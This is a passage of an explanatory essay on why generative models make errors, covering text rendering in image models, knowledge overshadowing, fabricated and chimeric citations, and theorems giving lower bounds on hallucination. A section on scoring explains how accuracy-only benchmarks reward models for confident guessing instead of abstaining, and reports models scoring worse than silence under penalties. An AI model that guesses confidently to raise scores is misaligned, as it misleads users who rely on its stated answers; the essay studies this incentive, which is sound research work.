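| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, the best open model | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 27.9 | 60.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.9 | 49.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.4 | 18.5 |

These are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and the judge gave full marks to at least one picture with damaged small print. Even so, the differences are very large. FLUX.1-dev, one of the models Lu and colleagues examined, shows the pattern they describe. Its letters are fairly legible but hardly ever form the requested text.

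Many models still do worse on longer text. The rating of Qwen-Image-2512, an open model, falls from 86.5 on the easiest English prompts, which average 490 characters, to 42.9 on the hardest, which average 2,387. The hardest prompts also spread the text over more places, so length may not be the only cause. In April 2026, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) still described text as the weakest area for nearly all the models it covered. The problem is nearly solved for shorter passages. According to *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), strong models have nearly reached the maximum score on LongText-Bench, whose passages average 120 characters.

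Developers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say what caused the improvement. *UltraText Bench* lists methods that give the model letter shapes as an extra input, encode the prompt character by character instead of in word pieces, or reward the model when text-recognition software can read the result. It doesn't test which matter most. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) credits its high scores to generating pixels directly, without the compressed code that most image models use and that can lose fine strokes. But in the same comparison, Qwen-Image, which uses such a code, scored about 0.94 out of 1 on LongText-Bench, against 0.98 for HiDream-O1-Image, so compression does not prevent good results.

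The improvement is weaker evidence against local generation bias than it may seem. The prompts in these tests contain every word that should appear, so the model has to copy text and doesn't need to learn which strings of letters are words. Once the prompt fixes each letter, the letters no longer depend on one another, and a model could in principle draw each one separately without misspelling anything. The networks trained on brackets and digits had to learn the rule from the pictures, without a prompt.

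Copying still requires some coordination. To avoid writing "quesstion", a model has to take account of the neighbouring letters when it draws each one, much as it has to take account of the other fingers to draw a hand with the right number. A model that draws thousands of characters almost without error must do this reliably, so the bias can't be an unavoidable result of training diffusion models.

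A better test of spelling would be a prompt that doesn't specify the words, such as "A newspaper reporting news", which Lu and colleagues also tried. To interpret the result, we would still have to know how the system works. Some systems, such as TextDiffuser-2, use a language model to plan the words before the image model draws them, so a correctly spelled headline might reflect only what the language model has learned.

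## How do language models build false statements from true pieces?

Language models seldom misspell words, but they can make the same kind of error with larger parts, combining correct pieces in a way that makes the whole wrong. A model may attach a real author to the wrong title or merge two people's lives into one biography, even if every detail comes from a correct training example.

### When a common association displaces a rare one

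Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, explain how a model can combine true pieces into a single false statement. Suppose two groups of training sentences share most of their words, and the few words that differ determine the right answer. If one group is much more common, the model may give that group's answer to a question that belongs to the other. They call this knowledge overshadowing.

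For example, when the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it answered Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The right answer is Yi Tay. The shared phrase "scaling laws" links Kaplan to Tay's paper, much as the journal linked Ames to Brandt's paper in the *Island Review* example.

Let X be the words the two questions share, b the words that identify the rarer case, and A the answer to the common one. The model should use P(answer | X, b), but if b has no influence, it uses P(answer | X) instead. If the common case appears five times as often as the rare one, then P(A | X) = 5/6, so a model that ignored b would answer the rare question wrongly 83% of the time. Its overall error rate would be only 28% if people asked the two questions in the same 5:1 ratio.

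To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial sentences made of random tokens, which let them control how often each sentence appeared. They counted how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, and divided this by how often it gave the common answer when that was correct. The resulting rate, R, grew with the logarithm of the ratio P between common and rare sentences:

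R = α · log(P / P₀)

α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. The experiments covered ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. R also grew with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare case. When the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary sentences, these curves predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

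The effect of size is surprising because larger models usually know more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models also generalise more strongly from common patterns. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's much larger systems.

A longer prompt led GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into an error. Asked for the probability that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box is alive when the box is opened, it correctly answered 0%. When researchers described the contents of the box at greater length, still specifying a dead cat, the model answered 50%, which is the answer to the familiar puzzle about a live cat. But the longer prompt also looks more like the familiar puzzle, so length may not be the only cause.

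### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the particular words that trigger a false output. They work with subsequences, which are selections of tokens from the prompt in their original order, with gaps allowed. The association between a subsequence s and an output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the prompt) / P(o in the output) ]

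A value of zero means s doesn't change how likely o is, and a value of log 10 means s makes o ten times as likely. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up. If two answers are equally common overall, the model then favours the one with the larger total. Independence can't hold exactly, because subsequences overlap. For example, any prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion".

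In one example, the open model Olmo-7B completes a text about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes "Elton John", who was not born in New York. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because he wrote songs for that film.

Sun and colleagues trace an error by keeping some of the prompt's tokens, replacing the others with varied text, and checking whether the same false output returns. In one case, GPT-4o was given only a paper's web address and summarised a different paper, a famous one from 2014 about the Adam optimisation method. They traced the error to fragments of the address, including digits that encode the year. When they replaced the request with a sentence about a cat in an enchanted garden, followed by a similar address, the model still named the Adam paper.

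Across seven kinds of task, keeping the half of the prompt that the new method selected reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for the best rival methods. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for exactly what the test measures, but the rates still show that a few words can trigger the same error in very different prompts.

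Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could also count how often documents containing a trigger contained the false output. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. In a simplified model of training, they showed that the signal for learning an association is at most proportional to its trigger's frequency times the error in the predicted probability. A language model may therefore learn rare associations slowly, even when its predictions for them are badly wrong.

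### Wrong answers when the right one is recoverable

An overshadowed fact may still be present in the model. Zhang and colleagues developed a method, CoDA, that masks words in the prompt one at a time to find those the model has neglected. It then scores each possible next token y by

log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt with those words masked)

The subtraction penalises answers that the model would give without the neglected words. This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, from 41.4% to 65.0% on the researchers' own questions about when events happened, without further training. The neglected words must have influenced the original predictions, but too weakly to change the answer.

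Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers inside models that had given wrong ones. They asked open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters factual questions, such as where a person was born. They then used the middle layers to estimate how strongly each model supported the first token of the right answer, compared with up to eight wrong answers of the same type. In a substantial fraction of failures, the right answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the model output a different token. With eight wrong answers, the right one would rank first by chance about one time in nine, so a single case is weak evidence. They used three methods to read the layers and compared one of them with a control trained on random labels.

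The final choice depends on the margin between the right token's score and that of its strongest rival. Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right token to the median level found in successful answers. In most of the models, this gave the right token the highest score in more than half of the failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, and the edit requires knowing the right answer in advance. A similar edit might also make a model choose a wrong answer.

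Better evidence comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The correct answer means the model must have had some access to the fact. Copying internal activity from the successful run into the failing one transferred some of the support for the right answer. Removing the part of the final state linked to general word frequency changed some choices but rarely restored the right answer, so a simple preference for common words does not explain most of these errors.

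### Ignorance and contradiction

If the training data never mention the chemist's birthday, the model has no right answer to recover. Sun and colleagues' measure separates this case from overshadowing, in which a wrong answer is much more strongly associated with the prompt than the right one. An overshadowed model should keep giving the same wrong answer when we repeat the question. If the birthday is missing from the data, no answer is strongly associated with the prompt, so the model's answer should vary. Repeating the question is only a rough test, because a model that copied a false date from its training data would also repeat it consistently.

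Contradicting a supplied text is different from stating a falsehood. The NQ-Swap test replaces a name in a document with another and asks a question that the document answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer only 8.5% of the time, and CoDA raised this to 26.8%. Overshadowing can lead a model to give the original name instead, which contradicts the document but may still be factually correct.

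### References with mismatched parts

References are useful for studying recombination because each part, such as the author list or journal, has a recorded correct value. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes "author bricolage", in which a model combines plausible surnames from a research field into a new author list. It also describes "venue laundering", in which a model assigns a title to a respectable journal or conference that never published it.

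İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a citation that mixes real and false details a chimeric reference. One example cites "ContrastiveMix", a real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching across languages, but lists the authors as Lin, Chen and Liu and changes the subject to understanding spoken language. Two other references included the real paper's correct identification number, so a program that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted them.

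İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%) in 50 survey papers about language models. Nine of the 13 were chimeric, and 11 were in two papers. The first version of the study reported that 17% of citations could not be traced, but that figure came mostly from errors in extracting text from PDF files, such as identification numbers joined to the next word. None of the 13 fabricated references was among the citations flagged in the first version.

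We can't tell from published references how often models make such errors, because people have usually handled the references before publication. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers, let them search the web, and asked for full references. The table shows how often selected fields were correct.

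| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% |
| Year | 88.3% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% |
| Title | 80.6% |
| Digital identifier (DOI) | 75.5% |
| All applicable fields | 50.9% |

The prompt already contained the first author and the title, so those scores partly measure copying. Most title errors were small formatting differences. When the researchers required every author's surname to match, the author score fell to 79.6%.

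The study scored nine fields. If errors in them were independent, only about 18% of references would be entirely correct, which is the product of the nine accuracies. In fact, 50.9% were entirely correct, because errors cluster. When the author was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 12% overall.

Omissions probably account for much of this clustering. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to models retrieving the wrong paper, but only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references had three or more fields from another work. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were made up and 1.0% came from another paper or version, so most of the errors in this test were not recombinations.

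Fabricated references in published work are rare but increasing. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers to find those citing at least one nonexistent work. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of such papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate per reference is much lower, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000.

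The audit used structured text files, which avoids the PDF problem that misled İlter. According to the letter reporting the audit, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, many of the fakes name real researchers and have plausible dates. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE TS conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One reference the study found in the field had a real paper's title, venue and identifier, but listed as authors several prominent researchers who had not written the paper.

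The timing suggests that language models are responsible for much of the increase, but we cannot tell from a reference alone how it was produced. İlter notes that a faulty memory or a corrupted reference database could produce some of the same mixtures. The totals also depend on the definition of hallucination. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, counts even the omission of one real author as a hallucination.

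### True facts in a false passage

Longer answers may combine true facts about different people into a description that fits none of them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models passages retrieved from Wikipedia and asked for a biography. For Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13B described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with the death date of a man known for American football.

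A standard measure, FActScore, gives this biography 100%. It splits a text into short factual claims and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Each claim about Hanley has support on one of the two men's pages, and FActScore doesn't check whether the same page supports them all. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best matches the group and checks every claim against that person's page.

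Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked against one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama ranks above Tulu on the first measure and below it on the second. It was good at copying sentences from the retrieved pages, which made its individual claims accurate, but worse at distinguishing between people. All three models date from 2023, and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about current error rates.

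Checking pairs of claims would catch the error about Hanley but would miss some similar errors. Suppose three people share a name: a living swimmer from Leeds, a swimmer from Cardiff who died in 1970, and a painter from Leeds who died in 1970. If a model writes a biography of a swimmer from Leeds who died in 1970, each pair of facts is true of one of these people, but, as with the seer's boxes, all three can't hold together.

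The order of events can also make a passage false. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test based on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the shuffled order. In the paper's example, Mike's violence comes before a breakup and Amy's outing with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

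The researchers measured the shuffling as the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, and at the hardest level only three to six would be reversed. They then tested whether automatic evaluators scored true summaries higher than altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which discards the order of events, averaged 50.45, as expected. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, reached 64.23.

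The altered stories contain only true events, but each implies false claims about their order. A checker could detect the error by also checking those claims, as the researchers' own method, DoveScore, does. It performed over 8% better than the other methods that check separate facts. Order is easier to check than identity because if every neighbouring pair of events is in the right order, the whole story is too. Causes need a separate check. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, where both facts are true but the second does not cause the first.

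MontageLie measures how well evaluators detect false passages built from true statements, not how often models write them unprompted. It still matters for error rates, because a rate calculated by checking each fact separately excludes these errors.

### Do errors multiply with length?

A common argument is that long outputs are bound to fail. If each step is independently correct with probability 0.99, the probability that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

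The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose that 1% of all steps are wrong across many answers of 100 steps each. If the errors are all in one answer in a hundred, which is wrong at every step, then 99% of answers are flawless, whereas no answer is flawless if each contains exactly one error.

By the chain rule, the probability that an answer has no errors is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct given that all earlier steps were. When errors cluster, these probabilities are higher than the average accuracy, because the average includes steps that follow a mistake. This is why far more of Rao and Callison-Burch's references were fully correct than would be expected if errors were independent.

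Clustering also makes bad answers worse. Sun and colleagues point out that a false statement already in the text can strengthen the associations that lead to further false statements. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a bad decision can lead to a flawed plan or a missed chance to correct an earlier mistake.

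The argument also assumes that an error is permanent. Suppose instead that a correct answer becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one gets repaired with probability r. After many steps, the probability that the answer is wrong settles at

e / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is about 5%, compared with 63% after 100 independent steps without repair. Longer answers can then be as reliable as shorter ones, but only if the model can find its mistakes.

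How well models correct such errors depends on what they can check against. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B reflect on its own answers, its accuracy on questions about when events happened rose only from 41.4% to 42.5%. Rao and Callison-Burch had newer models revise their references using records from a bibliographic database. This corrected 52.3% of the errors, introduced new ones in only 0.8% of the correct fields, and raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but an independent record gives a model information that its memory may lack.

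### How often do models hallucinate?

A model has no single hallucination rate, because tests differ in their questions and in what they count. The 2026 reference test alone gives very different rates for the same outputs.

| Model | References with any wrong or missing field | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.9% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4% | 88.9% |

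Only 1.8% of fields across the three models were hallucinated in the strictest sense, meaning that the value had no identifiable source. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched the web for nearly all of them.

For questions without a supplied source, Hu and colleagues cite accuracies of around 50% for leading models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They also cite a study in which leading models hallucinated in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks. Both figures come from earlier tests, and newer models have since replaced the three in the table, so none of these numbers measures how often the strongest models of December 2026 make errors.

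Two models with 50% accuracy can have different hallucination rates. One might answer half the questions correctly and decline the rest, stating nothing false, while the other answers every question and gets half of them wrong. To compare them, we need the shares of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions.

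## Must a model that says new things say some false ones?

A model could avoid falsehoods by only repeating true sentences from its training data or by declining every question, but useful models do more than that. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that reproduces the statistics of its training data must make false statements at a predictable rate, even if the data contain no errors. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works.

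### Facts, corpus and missing mass

Kalai and Vempala start with a finite set of possible statements, Ω. The true distribution, p, gives the probability that a randomly drawn document makes each statement. The trained model generates statements from a distribution g, without any prompt. The facts, F, are the statements with nonzero probability under p, and all other statements in Ω are hallucinations, H.

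The training corpus consists of n documents drawn independently from p, so everything in it is true. Let U be the set of statements that don't appear in the corpus. It contains all of H, plus the facts that the corpus misses. The total probability of those missing facts, p(U), is called the missing mass. It is the chance that the next document drawn from p states something new.

Since nobody knows the true distribution p, Kalai and Vempala treat it as chosen at random from many possibilities. Their results give the probability, given the corpus, that the model hallucinates at a certain rate. A model whose distribution g equals p would never hallucinate, but a learner trained only on the corpus could find p only by luck.

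They make two main assumptions. The first is that facts are sparse, meaning that no world has more than K of them, and K is tiny compared with the number of possible statements. The second, which they call regular facts, is that, given the corpus, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true.

### Calibration for a generator

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. To extend the idea to a generator, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average true probability. If p̄(y) is the average true probability in the group containing statement y, the miscalibration is

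Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

where the sum runs over all statements. It is zero for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

Suppose the birthdays of many obscure chemists together make up 1% of what documents state, and none of these birthdays appears in the training corpus. A model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over every possible date for each chemist is calibrated on this group, because the average probability it gives these statements is correct. But 364 of every 365 such statements are false. A model that never mentions these birthdays makes no mistakes about them, but its miscalibration is at least 0.01.

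### The lower bound

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state one of Kalai and Vempala's results in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, given the corpus,

g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g, p) − K(n + 1) / (δ|U|)

The left-hand side is the hallucination rate, and |U| is the number of unseen statements. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Replacing true probabilities with group averages leaves almost all of the missing mass on unseen statements, because these vastly outnumber the seen ones.
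2. A miscalibrated model can move some of that probability elsewhere, but no more than Mis(g, p).
3. Almost everything that remains falls on false statements, because facts are so rare among the unseen ones.

The last term of the bound covers the two small losses. On average, at most nK/|U| of the missing mass moves to seen statements in the first step, and at most K/|U| of the model's probability falls on unseen statements that are true. Dividing by δ turns a limit on the average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

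For example, let the missing mass be 0.20, the miscalibration 0.05, K/|U| one in a billion, n one million and δ 0.05. The last term is then 0.02, and with 95% probability the model hallucinates at a rate of at least

0.20 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13

With ten million documents and the same missing mass, the last term would be 0.20 and the bound would be useless. This weakness in the proof doesn't mean that the model has improved. Kalai and Vempala remove it by also assuming that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities. The last term then becomes 2K/(δ|U|), which is negligible here, and the bound rises to 0.15.

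A model that only repeats the corpus never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's miscalibration is at least p(U), which makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative.

The bound can't be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the estimated missing mass. It spreads that much probability evenly over the unseen statements and the rest evenly over the seen ones. It would be a terrible language model, since it would state common and obscure facts equally often.

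### Estimating the missing mass from facts seen once

The missing mass depends on the unknown distribution p, but it can be estimated well by the share of documents in the corpus whose fact appears exactly once. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

To see why it works, suppose we remove one document at random. The chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus is exactly the share of facts seen once. The removed document is a fresh draw from p relative to the other n − 1, so this is also the chance that a fresh draw is new. A fact with probability a adds a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of facts seen once and a(1 − a)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. These are almost equal when a is small.

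If 200,000 facts appear only once in a million documents, the estimate is 0.20. Using this estimate instead of the true missing mass lowers the bound in the example by only about 0.005.

The estimate depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala consider sentences that record who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. If half of these appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of its own lunch reports wrong. Few real references appear only once, because authors list their papers on their websites, other papers cite them, and several indexes record them. The theorem therefore gives no reason for models to invent references. It explains the chemist's wrong birthday much better than the nonexistent paper, which must have other causes, such as limited capacity or common associations overshadowing rare ones.

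### Experiments with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first empirical test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated each entry based only on the one before it, so they could easily combine parts of different films, much as the database join combined Ames with Brandt's paper. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

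This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but not with a simple one-to-one rule. Miscalibration, which lowers the bound, also rose with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

They also tried making models miscalibrated on purpose. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on artificial biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

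In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late increased it. The method probably works partly by making a model state the repeated facts more often, a bias Miao and Kearns warn about. A lower share of false statements therefore doesn't mean that the model knows more.

### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside the corpus, and they call the total probability of those statements, g(U), the innovation rate.

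A model that hallucinates must innovate, because everything in the corpus is true and any false statement is therefore new. The converse holds with high probability. By the equal-likelihood assumption, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true. There are at most K facts to share among |U| statements, so that chance is at most K/|U|. Any new statement the model can produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which gives

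P(g(H) > 0 | corpus) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

If K/|U| is one in a billion and δ is 0.05, at least 99.999998% of the model's new statements are false. So if a tenth of its statements are new, practically a tenth of all its statements are false.

Another bound is much lower but holds with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|:

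g(H) ≥ g(U) / (K + 1)

The proof has two cases, depending on the probability of the new statement the model is most likely to generate. If that probability is more than 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, the statement is almost certainly false, and its probability alone meets the bound. Otherwise, the K facts together can account for at most K/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, and the rest goes to false statements.

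Neither bound depends on n, so a larger corpus doesn't make a model's new statements more reliable. It can still reduce hallucination by leading the model to make fewer new statements. The theorems don't address whether it does, because they take the innovation rate as given.

Das and Srivastava do connect the innovation rate to the missing mass, but only weakly:

g(U) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − Mis(g, p)

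With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, this bound guarantees an innovation rate of only two in ten million for a perfectly calibrated model, and even a tiny miscalibration removes that guarantee. Kalai and Vempala's bound is therefore still more informative when its last term is small.

The experiments in *Innovation* are limited. On artificial biographies like those of Miao and Kearns, every new statement was false, which Das and Srivastava say one might have expected. They then trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a human judge and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged unable to be reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. But this test measures coherence, not truth, and simple models often write nonsense when they stop copying. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that it is unclear whether the relationship holds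 for modern language models.

### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing generation with classification. They divide the plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A classifier then has to tell them apart when half the examples are valid strings drawn from the true distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

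Any language model can serve as the classifier. It counts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. If γ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to strings above this threshold, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − γ

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the model wrongly accepts. The model generates each of these with probability greater than 1/|E|, but each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

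The other mistake is to reject a valid string. Suppose valid strings below the threshold make up 20% of the true distribution. If γ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its output below the threshold. Each valid string there has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its total output. The rest of the 20% must be errors.

Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make γ small, because if the model gave the strings above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss. Unlike the results of Kalai and Vempala and of Das and Srivastava, this inequality doesn't require unseen statements to be equally likely to be true. It depends instead on the misclassification rate, which may be low if the valid strings follow a pattern.

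Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". With questions included, the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is 2/364, so a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time implies a generation error of at least 19.5% minus γ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for random facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, minus some correction terms. This holds even if the training data include many examples of "I don't know".

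If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This guarantee needs a very large corpus, because one correction term lowers it by about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and still by 1.5 points for a hundred million.

In the paper's example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. We would expect the answers to vary like this if the model had no fact to recall.

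Misclassification can also result from a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in tokens, which makes letters hard to count, but the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that invented references also result from a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

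### Why tests reward guessing

These theorems describe models after pretraining, but developers then train the models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this effort. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in their 2025 paper, nine used this kind of scoring.

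The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, a model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Penalties for errors are an old idea, used in some school examinations. Telling the model the penalty lets it guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when mistakes are costly.

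To show how scoring affects a developer's choices, the 2026 paper tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers. The wrong shares are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

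| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every score.

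When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because the model used a different method there, choosing the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering, even with the rule stated. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their confidence better.

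The experiment shows that accuracy scores would favour the wrong choice, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination in released models comes from such choices. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) provides some further support, reporting that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated penalties are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

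### Are all unseen statements equally likely to be true?

The results of Kalai and Vempala and of Das and Srivastava depend on the equal-likelihood assumption, which is a good approximation for some facts and badly wrong for others.

Suppose the corpus gives the birthdays of 500 out of 1,000 people. Strictly, the assumption fails, because once we know someone's birthday, the other 364 dates are false for that person. For each of the remaining 500 people, every date has a 1/365 chance of being correct. The average chance over all unseen statements is about 1/729, so the most likely ones are about twice as likely to be true as the average.

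Both papers allow for such cases with a number r, the most by which any unseen statement's chance of being true may exceed the average. Das and Srivastava's bound becomes

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − rK/(δ|U|))

With r = 2 and δ = 0.05, at least 89% of the new birthday statements are false. The conclusion holds because knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's.

Another example replaces the birthdays with pages of 30 eight-bit strings, where a page is valid only if every string has an even number of 1s. About one possible page in a billion is valid, so facts are as sparse as in the earlier example. A model that has learned the rule can keep writing new pages without a mistake, whereas the equal-likelihood assumption implies that nearly every new page would be wrong. Once the corpus has made the rule clear, any unseen page that follows it is certain to be valid, so r is about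 a billion and the bound falls to zero.

The equal-likelihood assumption therefore excludes the structure that lets a model recombine parts correctly. Real models do learn such structure. Favero and colleagues' networks, given enough data, produced new strings that obeyed their grammar at every level. An image model that draws a new hand with five fingers also produces something new without error, but the assumption would give that picture no better chance of being realistic than grey static.

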